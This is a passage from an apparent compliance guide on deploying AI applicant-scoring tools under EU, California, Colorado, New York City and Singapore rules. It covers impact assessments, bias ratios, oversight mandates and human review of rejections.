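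FRA (2025) found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess or mitigate risks to fundamental rights systematically. Its evidence comes from interviews in several countries, including Ireland, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through five phases. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers EU-funded researchers a method that includes a role for the people affected, though the note is not official EU guidance.

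The private employer still has some duties under the AI Act. From December 2027 it must tell applicants in Dublin that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

### California's risk assessment

California's privacy regulations require a risk assessment before a business starts certain kinds of processing. These include processing sensitive personal information, such as ethnic origin, and using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a significant decision, such as hiring. A business must also do an assessment before it uses personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or infers a job applicant's or worker's ability or performance by systematically observing them in that role.

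If the Sacramento recruiters meet the three conditions for human involvement, the tool is not ADMT and the business does not need an assessment on that ground, but it could still need one for other reasons. Software that analyses recordings of interviews might count as systematic observation. If the office collects applicants' ethnicity to check the scores for bias, it is processing sensitive information, and the regulations' exemption for routine staff administration does not seem to cover that.

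The assessment must identify the specific purpose of the processing, which the business may not describe in generic terms, and the categories of personal information it will use. It must also cover how the business will collect, use and keep the information, roughly how many people the processing affects, what the business tells them, and who else receives the data. For ADMT, the business must describe the system's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, and how it will use the output to make decisions. The business then weighs the benefits against the negative effects on consumers' privacy, which may include discrimination, and lists its safeguards. Unlike Article 27, the regulations state the goal of restricting or prohibiting processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits.

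They are also more specific about who must be involved. Employees whose work includes the processing must take part in the assessment, so the employer should ask a recruiter how the scores will be used in practice rather than rely on the procurement team's account. The report must record whether the business will go ahead, who supplied the information, and the names and positions of those who reviewed or approved it, apart from lawyers giving legal advice. At least one approver must have the authority to take part in deciding whether the processing begins.

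A business that starts such processing on or after 1 January 2026 must finish the assessment beforehand. If Sacramento was already using the tool in 2025 and still does, it has until 31 December 2027 to finish. The business must review each assessment at least every three years, update it within 45 days of a material change, and keep it for as long as the processing continues or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is longer.

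For assessments made in 2026 and 2027, businesses must give the California Privacy Protection Agency summary information by 1 April 2028, including how many they conducted and for which activities. A member of the executive management team who is directly responsible for compliance must attest to this information under penalty of perjury. The attestation covers whether the assessments took place and gives little information about their quality. Businesses must submit the full reports only if the Agency or the Attorney General demands them, and then have 30 days to do so.

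Under the regulations, a business can use an assessment it prepared under another law if that assessment meets all of California's requirements. The employer could start from its Dublin DPIA and add the tool's logic, the list of contributors and the named approver.

### What Denver needs without an assessment

Colorado law now puts the main duty to provide documentation before first use on the developer. From 1 January 2027, a developer must give each deployer a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses. It must also describe the categories of training data, as far as it knows them, and the tool's known limitations, including when not to use it. The developer must provide instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and meaningful human review, where these apply, and the information the deployer needs for its notices and explanations. A developer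 that withholds any of this information must tell the deployer.

The employer also needs these documents when a rejected applicant asks for a human review, because the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the score. The developer's list does not expressly include those factors. It refers to what a deployer needs for notices and explanations, which the Act covers in a different section from review. The employer should therefore ask for the principal factors before it signs the licence, while it still has some bargaining power.

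Developers must provide these documents only for uses they marketed, configured or licensed the tool for. If a Denver recruiter pasted CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asked it to rank them, the chatbot's maker would probably not have to give the employer any documents. The employer could still have all of a deployer's duties for a use that nobody had documented.

The employer's own task before use is to notify applicants. It must tell them clearly that it uses or will use a covered tool in a decision affecting them, and how they can get more information. A prominent public notice is enough if people can easily reach it where they deal with the employer, for instance through a link next to the "apply" button. Applicants who come through a job board may never see the employer's careers page, so the link has to appear on the job board too. The notice must be reasonably accessible to people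 with disabilities and people with limited English. A dated copy of each page that carried the notice will show later that it was posted before the tool scored its first applicant.

### New York City's audit and the federal agencies' rules

In New York City, an employer must have the yearly bias audit required by Local Law 144 before it uses a covered hiring tool. The city does not require a general assessment. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The law has been in force throughout 2026, but a state audit found the city's enforcement weak.

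The city's rules cover fewer tools than the law's wording appears to. A tool counts if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If the employer opened a New York office, it might not need an audit as long as its recruiters really weighed the score as one factor among several. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though discrimination law still applies.

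The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deployment, an agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment covering its purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, the results of an independent review and the acceptance of remaining risk.

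Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet them, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The memorandum does not bind private employers. It requires federal agencies to do a fuller assessment before use than a private deployer in Colorado must do.

### Working out the impact ratio

New York's audit and many voluntary checks use an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool favours members of different groups. Suppose the employer runs the tool on last year's 12,000 applications before launch and looks at the 2,400 highest scorers, the number it usually advances.

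| | Applicants | Advance | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7,000 | 1,540 | 22% |
| Group B | 5,000 | 860 | 17.2% |
| Both | 12,000 | 2,400 | 20% |

The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, which here is 17.2 ÷ 22 = 0.78. Under a rule of thumb in US enforcement agencies' 1978 guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue under federal employment law.

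Comparing the ratio with the threshold is not enough. If 20 more people from group B had advanced, their rate would be 17.6 per cent and the ratio exactly 0.80, but the gap between the groups would still be more than four percentage points. With numbers this large, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.5 points. In a small office, by contrast, one person's result can put the ratio below the threshold. If 11 of 50 applicants in group A and 5 of 29 in group B advance, the ratio is again 0.78, but one more person from group B would raise it to 0.94.

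The result also depends on the measure. For tools that give scores, New York's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 3,700 people in group A (52.9 per cent of the group) and 2,300 in group B (46 per cent) do so. The ratio of those shares is 0.87, which looks comfortable, but the same scores give a ratio of 0.78 when comparing the shares the employer would advance. An employer that selects the top fifth should calculate the ratio at that cutoff, whatever an audit reports at the median.

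To calculate any of these, the employer must know which group each applicant belongs to. In Dublin, data on sex or age needs no special permission, but the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health or religion. A new Article 4a of the AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), allows deployers to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though it does not oblige anyone to run the check. Deployers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and record why. Other parties may not have access to the sensitive data, so the office could not send applicants' ethnicity to the vendor and ask for a ratio.

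Testing the tool on real applications from Dublin involves processing personal data, so the DPIA has to cover the test and be completed before it starts.

### What the file should record next

A ratio of 0.78 with no further entry is awkward evidence, because it shows that the employer knew of the gap but not how it responded. The next entry should explain which possible causes the employer investigated and what it found.

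Sometimes the tool isn't the cause of a gap in selection rates. Suppose the employer fills two kinds of post and, to match the number of interviews it can hold, advances 30 per cent of applicants for the first and 10 per cent for the second, with identical rates for both groups. If 4,200 people from group A and 1,800 from group B apply for the first kind, and 2,800 and 3,200 apply for the second, then 1,540 people from group A and 860 from group B advance. The ratio of the groups' overall selection rates is 0.78, even though their rates are equal within each kind of post, because group B applied more often for the more competitive posts. The file should include the breakdown by post, since a biased score could produce the same overall ratio.

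If the gap remains within each kind of post, the employer has to look at what the tool measures. It might find that the tool lowers scores for breaks in employment longer than six months, which are more common in group B. It could then ask the vendor to remove that factor. It should not set a lower cut-off for group B, because US federal law forbids adjusting employment test scores or cut-offs by race, sex, religion or national origin.

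The employer would then repeat the test, preferably on a different year's applications to avoid tuning the tool to one set of people. Suppose 1,470 of 7,000 applicants in group A now advance (21 per cent), and 930 of 5,000 in group B (18.6 per cent). The ratio of 0.89 meets the four-fifths threshold, but the gap of 2.4 percentage points is still larger than chance would usually explain. Whoever approves the launch has to say why that gap is acceptable, for example because it follows from a licence that the job requires.

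A usable entry could be quite short:

- **Result:** ratio of 0.78 in the test of 5 October, on version 4.1 of the tool
- **Cause:** points deducted for employment gaps, confirmed by running the scores without that factor
- **Change:** factor removed in version 4.2; ratio of 0.89 in the test of 2 November
- **Decision:** approved for Denver from 4 January, with a repeat test after three months; not approved for posts that had fewer than 100 applicants in the test
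- **Taken by:** the head of recruitment, by name, with the date and the reasons for accepting the remaining gap

The limit on small posts is useful evidence that the approver could refuse something and did. If the head of recruitment rejected the vendor's first version, the employer should keep a record of that refusal too.

### Late assessments and vendors' assessments

Where the law requires an assessment before use, one dated after launch proves a breach. A late assessment also cannot show that anyone weighed the risks before the employer decided to use the tool. At 12,000 applications a year, the tool will have scored about 3,000 applicants before an assessment three months late is written, and its writer has a motive to find that nothing went wrong. An employer that discovers it has no assessment should still write one, with the true date and an account of what has happened since launch.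 California's grace period makes a later assessment lawful for older uses, but it is no better as evidence of what the employer considered at the start.

Deployers often miss the date of first use because a system is still in pilot. In the opinion piece *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma, a consultant who has assessed about a dozen deployers, describes asking a room to name every AI system in use. People list the obvious three or four, and then human resources mentions a screening tool in pilot. If recruiters see the tool's scores while deciding on real applicants, the employer has already begun to use it. Sharma's sample is small, but his first remedy, an inventory of systems with a written reason for treating each one as high-risk or not, takes little work.

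He also warns that a vendor's certificates and audit evidence cannot replace the deployer's own. A vendor might report a ratio of 0.92 across all its customers, while the employer's own applicants, vacancies and cut-off gave 0.78. The EU AI Act lets deployers rely on a provider's assessment in similar cases, and New York's rules allow an audit to use pooled data from several employers under certain conditions. But the vendor's document describes the product and leaves out the four recruiters, the minutes they have for each file and the manager who can switch the tool off. If the employer's assessment matches the vendor's word for word, an investigator has good reason to doubt that anyone at the employer thought about those things before launch.

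## Naming the people responsible and giving them authority

The launch decision in the employer's file bears the head of recruitment's name. Once the tool is running, the employer also needs people who monitor it and can reverse its results and switch it off. The EU AI Act requires deployers to assign that work to individuals. Colorado requires a designated individual only for the review that a rejected applicant may request. Singapore's financial regulator expects banks and insurers to record who is accountable for their AI systems and makes the board accountable for overall oversight.

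None of the three requires a mandate, which is a written grant of authority to a named person or role to approve, change, override or stop a system. But without one, an employer may have to rely on people's memories to prove, years later, that a recruiter was free to disagree with a score.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Under Article 26(2), a deployer of a high-risk system must assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. The duty will apply to the Dublin office from December 2027 at the earliest. The Act does not define these terms, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. McClune (2026) complains in the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you* that "Nobody says who exactly the person is." It is true that the Act specifies no job title, but a single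 title could hardly suit both a hospital and a bank.

For a hiring tool, competence mostly means knowing the job the applicant wants, and training means knowing the tool. A recruiter may judge accountants very well and still not know that the tool gives low scores to foreign diplomas. Even if the documents give her authority to depart from the score, managers can take it away in practice. If every departure needs a form and two signatures, and her bonus depends on filling posts quickly, she will rarely depart from the score. The word "support" probably covers this problem, as well as her need for time and for access to someone who can explain an odd result.

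Article 14 binds the provider, which must design the system so that the deployer's overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Each also needs something from the deployer. For the hiring tool, the division might look like this:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the vendor supplies | What the employer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and detect faults | Instructions that list known weaknesses | Training on those weaknesses, and time to look for odd patterns |
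| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it | A screen that shows the application alongside the score | Practice on files that the tool scored wrongly |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 41 means and what lowered it | A recruiter who can compare that explanation with the job's requirements |
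| Decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to record a decision that departs from the score | Permission to use it without approval |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop control | Permission to use it, and another way to handle applications |

The vendor can meet its side of the last row while the employer fails to meet its own, for instance if the product has a stop control but only the IT department has the login. If the product has no stop control, the employer can't fix that by writing a generous mandate, so it should check for the control before signing the licence.

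The requirement to stop safely matters even for software that only produces numbers. Suppose the overseer stops the tool when it has scored 140 of the 200 applicants for a post. If the database treats a missing score as zero, the other 60 drop to the bottom of the list. The employer has to decide in advance what happens to them, and the simplest option is for recruiters to read all 200 files without scores.

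The Act sets a minimum number of overseers in only one case. When a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a station, produces a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, such as a hiring tool, the deployer may assign one person or several.

### The reviewer Colorado requires

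Colorado's statute gives rejected applicants an opportunity for meaningful human review where commercially reasonable. It defines that review as one conducted by an individual "designated by the deployer" who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained in conducting reviews and have enough information to understand the tool's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors.

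A Colorado reviewer therefore examines one decision after it is made, while an EU overseer monitors the system as it runs. Colorado's definition does not give the reviewer power to stop the tool. An employer that reused its Denver designation in Dublin would have named someone who could reverse a decision against one applicant but could not stop the tool from mis-scoring the next.

The statute sets no deadline for the designation, but an employer that delays it until the first request will have to find and train a reviewer while the applicant waits. It may be tempted to refuse the review because it has nobody qualified. According to the National Law Review, the adopted rules count the availability of qualified personnel as a factor in whether a review is commercially reasonable. But a shortage that the employer caused by training nobody is a weak justification for refusing.

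The definition does not exclude the recruiter who made the original decision from being the reviewer, but a different person is the better choice. The reviewer must not default to the tool's output, and a recruiter who has already agreed with the score will struggle to show that she did not default to it on review.

The employer can estimate how much time the reviewer needs. If 4,000 of its applications fall under Colorado law and it rejects the same share of them as elsewhere, it makes 3,900 rejections. If 3 per cent of those applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the reviewer needs about 58 hours a year. If 10 per cent ask, she needs 195 hours, or almost five weeks of full-time work. An employer that designates a recruiter as the reviewer and adds these hours to her existing workload has not given her the means to do the job.

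The reviewer need not be an employee. The October draft of the rules allowed internal or external reviewers, according to the National Law Review's (2026) guide for employers. An outside reviewer needs a contract that lets her reverse the employer's decision, because a reviewer who can only recommend changes lacks the authority the statute requires. The contract should also say whether she may use AI herself. McClune cites a report that several contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. They were training a model, not reviewing decisions about people, but a reviewer with a long queue faces the same temptation to let AI do the work.

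### Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has finalised its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. According to *Guidelines on artificial intelligence risk management* by Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, MAS consulted on the guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and issued the final text on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, and take effect in two phases. MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, but the regulator considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risks, so they carry more weight than Singapore's voluntary AI frameworks.

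Under the guidelines, the board and senior management should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities and set the institution's risk appetite (the level of risk it is prepared to accept), policies and procedures. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) adds that they must regularly review those policies and establish internal reporting of AI incidents. Basic policies are enough for low-impact uses such as proofreading emails.

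An institution can use its existing governance structures for this, without creating a new committee, if they provide adequate oversight and coordination between departments. MAS said so in response to a consultation question, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* reports that the consultation draft had proposed dedicated cross-functional oversight for institutions with material AI risks. The draft also proposed that a designated control function, a department such as risk or compliance that checks the business units, help identify where the institution uses AI. The draft is no longer current, so a bank should confirm the control function's role in the final text before relying on it.

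The AI inventory is the most useful record for showing who is responsible. It should list the systems and models in use, their approved uses, their training data and the people accountable for them. A bank's entry for a credit model might list personal loans to existing customers as the approved use and the head of retail credit as the accountable person. If a branch starts using the model for small-business loans, anyone who reads the entry can see that this use isn't approved and whom to tell.

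DBS, Singapore's largest bank, says it already tracks all its AI models in a central repository and makes senior management and the board accountable for them, according to The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (2026). The bank supplied this account for a toolkit that MAS and 24 firms developed together.

Institutions must have board oversight, the inventory and risk assessments in place from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet the expectations on human oversight, staff capability and third-party AI, according to *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026), a report in Singapore's Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao. For up to a year, a bank could therefore follow the guidelines while its inventory named someone as accountable for a model she could not override. The bank would do better to decide what powers she has when it adds her name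 to the inventory.

### What a contract with the vendor can transfer

An employer can pay a vendor to do almost any of the work, including hosting the records, sending the notices, drafting the explanations and training the reviewers. But if the vendor fails to send the notices, the employer has still breached Colorado law and can only claim against the vendor under their contract.

The contract can also require more of the vendor than the law does. Colorado developers must notify deployers of material updates "within a reasonable time", and they may do so through public release notes if they alert each deployer directly. That could let the vendor announce a change after it has taken effect. The contract can require the vendor to give ten days' notice before a change, keep each version's records for as long as the employer needs them, and switch the tool off within an hour when the overseer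 asks.

Liability for discrimination is harder to move. Under Colorado's Act, a rejected applicant who sues under state discrimination law may hold both the employer and the vendor liable, and the fault is divided according to each one's share. The vendor is liable only as far as the employer used the tool in a way that the vendor intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. (Applicants are testing a vendor's liability under federal law in *Mobley v. Workday*.)

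The Act's ban on indemnities does not protect an employer that used the tool in a way the vendor never intended, if the vendor met its own documentation duties. For example, an employer might have a licence that covers hiring but use the scores to choose whom to lay off. If the layoffs prove discriminatory, the vendor is not liable under the Act, and a clause making the employer pay the vendor's costs may be enforceable. The person who approves uses of the tool should therefore have a copy of the licence.

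An employer that hires through a staffing firm may never see the firm's AI tool. The National Law Review explains that the October draft made the employer responsible for compliance if it hired from a shortlist the tool had produced, although the employer could contract with the firm for help. The reasoning is that the employer still makes the consequential decision, and the shortlist has limited its choice.

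Suppose an agency's tool scores 400 people for a Denver post, the agency sends the ten best, and the employer hires one. The employer is plainly responsible for the other nine on the shortlist. The 390 the agency left out are a harder case, since the employer may not know their names. The agency may be a deployer too, because it used the tool to decide whom to leave out. The contract should specify who sends those 390 people their explanations and require that the employer receive copies, because the 30 days start on the date of the decision, even if the employer learns of it later.

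In Dublin the agency would probably be the only deployer under the EU AI Act, because the employer only receives ten names. The employer could still have duties under the GDPR. Singapore's guidelines are closer to Colorado's position, since a financial institution remains accountable for AI in its services even if a third party developed and operates it. Lianhe Zaobao reports that an institution should get enough assurance from the vendor and add its own controls where that assurance falls short. An institution that can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

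### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, makes a substantial modification to it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. It then has to meet the provider's obligations, including risk management, technical documentation, a conformity assessment before use and registration in an EU database. When a company only rebrands the product, a contract may allocate those obligations differently.

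A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the intended purpose. The Dublin office remains a deployer if it moves the cut-off from 60 to 55 and the instructions allow customers to set their own. If its engineers retrain the model on the employer's past hires, which the vendor did not foresee, the office may well become the provider, because new training data can change the tool's accuracy and bias.

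A recruiter who sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs has given it a high-risk use, and the employer could become the provider of that system without having written any code. The chatbot's original maker then has to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Many chatbots come with usage policies that restrict such uses, so an employer cannot count on the maker's help.

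In Denver the employer would remain a deployer because of Colorado's exemption for internal tools. It would lose the exemption if it offered its modified chatbot to an unrelated company for use in hiring.

The mandate should therefore prohibit these changes unless someone with legal advice approves them. Otherwise a recruiter in Dublin could turn her employer into a provider by making one on her own.

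### A sample mandate

The employer could write this for its Denver office:

> From 4 January 2027, Joan Pruitt, senior recruiter, oversees version 4.2 of the applicant-scoring tool for the Denver posts listed in the launch approval. She may read any application, disregard any score and reverse any rejection without anyone's approval. She reviews rejections when applicants ask, except her own decisions, which Neil Haddad reviews. She may stop the tool for all Denver posts at any time by switching off scoring in the applicant database, and she tells Carol Dietz, head of recruitment, the same day. Only Ms Dietz may restart it, and she records her reasons. Ms Pruitt may not change the cut-off, retrain the tool, accept a new version or use the tool for promotions, pay or layoffs. When she is absent, Mr Haddad has the same powers and limits. Both completed training on version 4.2 on 1 December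 2026. The company allows four hours a week for this work. This mandate ends on 3 January 2028, or as soon as the tool's version or use changes.

Ms Pruitt can stop the tool alone, but she can't restart it. This makes it easy to stop the tool on a suspicion, which is right when a fault affects every new applicant, and it keeps a tired recruiter from switching it back on to clear a backlog. Ms Dietz also has an interest in filling posts quickly, so a cautious employer might let someone outside recruitment decide whether to restart it.

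Staff will stop the tool only if they can handle the work without it. Denver receives 4,000 applications a year, or about 80 a week. Reading two weeks' applications without scores would take 16 hours at six minutes each, which two recruiters could manage.

The four hours a week come to about 200 hours a year. That would just cover the reviews if 10 per cent of rejected applicants asked for one, leaving no time to watch the tool. The employer would have to allow more hours if requests approached that level.

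Dublin needs its own mandate, with a local overseer and a reference to the vendor's instructions for use, which the Act requires deployers to follow. The Denver text would need few other changes.

### Where mandates fail

The EU Act requires natural persons to oversee the tool, and Colorado requires an individual, but many organisations would name a committee. A committee can set policy and approve a launch. But if it meets every quarter, the tool scores about 3,000 people between meetings, and no member has to act if the tool starts rejecting everyone with a foreign degree. The committee can fix this by naming in its minutes the person who acts between meetings and the person who takes over when she is away.

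A named overseer may still be unable to stop the system. The employer can check this with a drill, asking Ms Pruitt to stop the tool on an ordinary working day and measuring how long it takes. If she has to file a request with the IT department, which deals with it two days later, the tool will have scored almost 100 more applicants across the three offices by then. A dated note of the drill, with the time it took and any changes the employer made afterwards, is better evidence of authority than the mandate.

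Often the only record of training is a calendar invitation. Colorado requires the reviewer to be trained, and the employer would have to show what Ms Pruitt learned and which version of the tool her training covered. A usable record includes the date, the trainer, the version, the materials and her answers to a few practice files, including one that the tool scored wrongly.

Colorado's three years run from each decision, so the employer may also have to keep that record for more than three years after the training. If Ms Pruitt trains in December 2026 and reviews a rejection on 15 December 2027, the employer needs proof of her training until at least 15 December 2030, even if she left the company in 2028. It must keep the mandate that was in force on the day of the review for just as long, so it should archive old mandates and not overwrite them.

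Mandates also go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose a manager in Denver starts using the tool in June to score staff for promotion. Ms Pruitt is still listed as the tool's overseer, but her mandate covers only hiring, so nobody oversees its use for promotions. The vendor may not have intended that use either. The end clause in the sample works only if someone notices the new use, and Ms Pruitt is unlikely to hear of it if the manager has his own login. An inventory entry like those MAS expects would help, provided that whoever grants logins has to check the approved use first.

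## Human review of individual decisions

Joan Pruitt, who oversees the tool in Denver, can reverse any rejection, but most rejected applicants won't ask her to unless the employer tells them they can. Colorado's procedure therefore begins with a notice to the applicant. California lets people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it, and the EU AI Act gives them a right to an explanation.

### From rejection to closed review in Colorado

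An applicant can request a review after an adverse outcome if the tool materially influenced the decision, without pointing to an error or giving a reason. The statute requires the designated reviewer to have the training, information and authority described earlier and to consider "relevant, available primary evidence". For a job application, that means the CV, the cover letter, any work sample and any interview notes, but not the tool's summary of the CV. The word "available" probably means that the employer does not have to commission new evidence, but a licence certificate attached to the applicant's request is available, so the reviewer must read it.

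According to Staney, the statute sets the first deadline below and the adopted rules set the others. In the example, the employer rejects an applicant on 15 January 2027, and the applicant asks for information on 16 February and for a review on 20 February.

| What the employer must do | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the rejection and the tool's part in it | 30 days after the decision | 14 February |
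| Answer a request for more information | 15 days | 3 March |
| Confirm that it has received a request for review | 10 days | 2 March |
| Complete the review | 45 days | 6 April |

The August draft also contained the 10-day and 45-day periods, according to the employment law firm Ogletree. Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) counts the 45 days from receipt of the request, as does the example. The rules were not yet final in early December, so the employer should check Rules 7 and 8 in the published version before building these periods into its software.

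In the example, 81 days pass between the rejection and the last day for the review, and by then somebody else may have the job. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft required deployers to pause the adverse outcome during the review where possible. A landlord can postpone an eviction for six weeks more easily than an employer can keep a job open. But the employer controls much of the 81-day delay. If it sends the explanation on the day of the rejection and the applicant asks for a review five days later, Ms Pruitt can finish before the interviews end.

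### A notice that an applicant can use

Besides the plain-language account of the decision and the tool's part in it, the statute requires an explanation of the applicant's rights and a simple way to request more information. Under the October draft, notices would also have to give the principal reasons for the outcome, any score or inference used and the data behind it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). They would have to identify any factor that automatically disqualified the applicant and anything missing from an incomplete application.

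An applicant told only that "our software did not identify you as a match" has nothing to dispute. If she is told instead that the tool counted three years of payroll experience, that the post requires five, and that a recruiter saw both her CV and her score of 41, she can check those facts and, if she has worked in payroll for seven years, object to the count. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people need to be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the August draft similarly ruled out unexplained internal codes.

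The applicant may also correct facts the employer used, such as the dates of a job, but the statute does not require the employer to correct opinions, predictions or scores. She therefore cannot demand that her score of 41 be changed to 70. The employer could run the corrected file through the tool again, but it should not show Ms Pruitt the new score, because the rules bar the use of AI to help with the review.

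Lenders and schools can reuse some of their existing procedures. A creditor's notice under federal credit law is enough if it also meets Colorado's requirements, but the right to review still applies. Schools and universities subject to the federal student-records law can also use their existing appeal processes for the review, if they offer a reasonable way to ask for correction and reconsideration.

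### Reviewing without AI

Under the adopted rules, as quoted by Staney, AI "may not assist" in the review. This ban can't be meant to keep Ms Pruitt from knowing the original score, because the statute entitles her to information about the output and the main factors behind it. She needs that information to find out what went wrong.

Ms Pruitt clearly may not use a second model's opinion, but it is less clear whether she may ask a chatbot to summarise a long CV. MultiState describes the August draft as barring ADMT, a term that excludes tools people use solely to summarise, so on that wording a summary might be allowed. But Staney describes the ban as covering AI generally, and the reviewer has to consider primary evidence in any case, so the safer course is for Ms Pruitt to read the file and write the reasons herself. She should be able to use a spell-checker, since the statute excludes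 it by name.

Under the August draft, the reviewer should also be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, and should not be that person's subordinate. Under the Denver mandate, Neil Haddad reviews Ms Pruitt's rejections. If he reports to her, the employer should find another reviewer.

### Refusing a review

The employer only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable", but it needs specific evidence to refuse. Besides the availability of qualified staff, the National Law Review lists the potential harm to the person, the cost of the review and its technical feasibility as relevant factors under the adopted rules.

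Before the rules existed, Ogletree asked whether an employer with hundreds or thousands of rejected applicants could reasonably be expected to reconsider every decision. The factors do not answer that directly, but the employer reviews only the rejections that people ask it to review. If 1,000 people receive notices and 20 ask for a review, the reviews cost $750 at 45 minutes each and $50 an hour. Few employers could show that this is unreasonable.

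An employer can more easily defend refusing a review when the review could achieve little. If it cancelled the vacancy and hired nobody, it could show the dated cancellation. If one person sent the same CV for 30 similar posts and asked for 30 separate reviews, it could review one application thoroughly and explain why the result applies to the others. Its file should hold the request, the estimated hours, the staff available that month and the name of whoever refused. A standing policy of refusing every review in high-volume hiring would provide none of this evidence.

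Ogletree also asked whether different levels of review could be justified. The words "to the extent" suggest that they can. A recruiter can check in five minutes whether an applicant for a nursing post holds a current licence, but reviewing a disputed judgement about experience takes much longer. Every review has to meet the statutory definition, so even a short one needs a trained reviewer and the primary evidence.

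According to MultiState, the August draft reversed the default for the most serious cases by presuming that human review was reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. A hiring rejection would rarely qualify. A landlord or a hospital should check whether the presumption is in the final text.

### How much work the requests create

The Denver office rejects 3,900 applicants a year, but Colorado's law also covers state residents who apply for jobs elsewhere. If a tenth of the 7,800 people whom the Sacramento and Dublin offices reject live in Colorado, perhaps because they applied for remote jobs, the employer must explain another 780 rejections. The total is then 4,680 a year, or 40 per cent of its 11,700 rejections.

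If 2 per cent of those people ask for a review, the employer has about 94 reviews to do a year. At 45 minutes each, they take about 70 hours. The 45 minutes might consist of 10 to find the file and the tool's documents, 15 to compare the evidence with the job's requirements, 10 to write the reasons and 10 to reply to the applicant. A review therefore takes more than seven times as long as a recruiter's first reading, which takes six minutes.

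Nobody knows yet how many people will request a review, because the right does not exist until January. At 45 minutes a review, requests from 5.7 per cent of the 4,680 would take up all of the roughly 200 hours in Ms Pruitt's mandate. About 16 of the 94 reviews would concern posts outside Denver, which her mandate does not cover, so the employer has to extend it or name another reviewer.

Requests may also arrive together. If the employer rejects 1,500 people in a day at the end of a recruitment campaign and 6 per cent ask for a review, it receives 90 requests within a few weeks. Reviewing them would take 67 hours, or about two hours of every working day until the deadline. Sending the explanations in batches of 300 a week would spread the work, as long as the last batch goes out within 30 days of the decision.

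Business groups expected a much heavier burden. CCIA warned that applying the same duties to routine operational matters as to hiring and dismissal "would overwhelm any realistic compliance regime", and it asked for a materiality threshold. The statute already excludes low-stakes and routine decisions that don't materially influence access to a job or service, so the warning matters mostly for borderline cases such as pricing. Crenshaw asked for staged compliance dates and singled out human review as a high-impact obligation. He also complained that the Department had published no quantitative estimate of the rules' cost, a reasonable complaint because small firms could have used the figures. For this employer, at least, 70 hours is less than 1 per cent of its four recruiters' working time.

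### California's opt-out or appeal

The employer in Sacramento must offer applicants an opt-out or an appeal only if its recruiters don't meet the three conditions for human involvement and no exception applies. Zweifel-Keegan explains that an opt-out means the business decides by an alternative process, and an appeal goes to a person with authority to overturn the decision.

California requires businesses to give notice before use that describes the alternative process and the right to opt out, and says that the business may not retaliate against anyone who uses these rights. Afterwards, people can ask for the output about them, the parameters that produced it and how the business used it. Colorado's statute gives applicants less information about how the tool works but requires a review, where commercially reasonable, even when a recruiter took part in the original decision.

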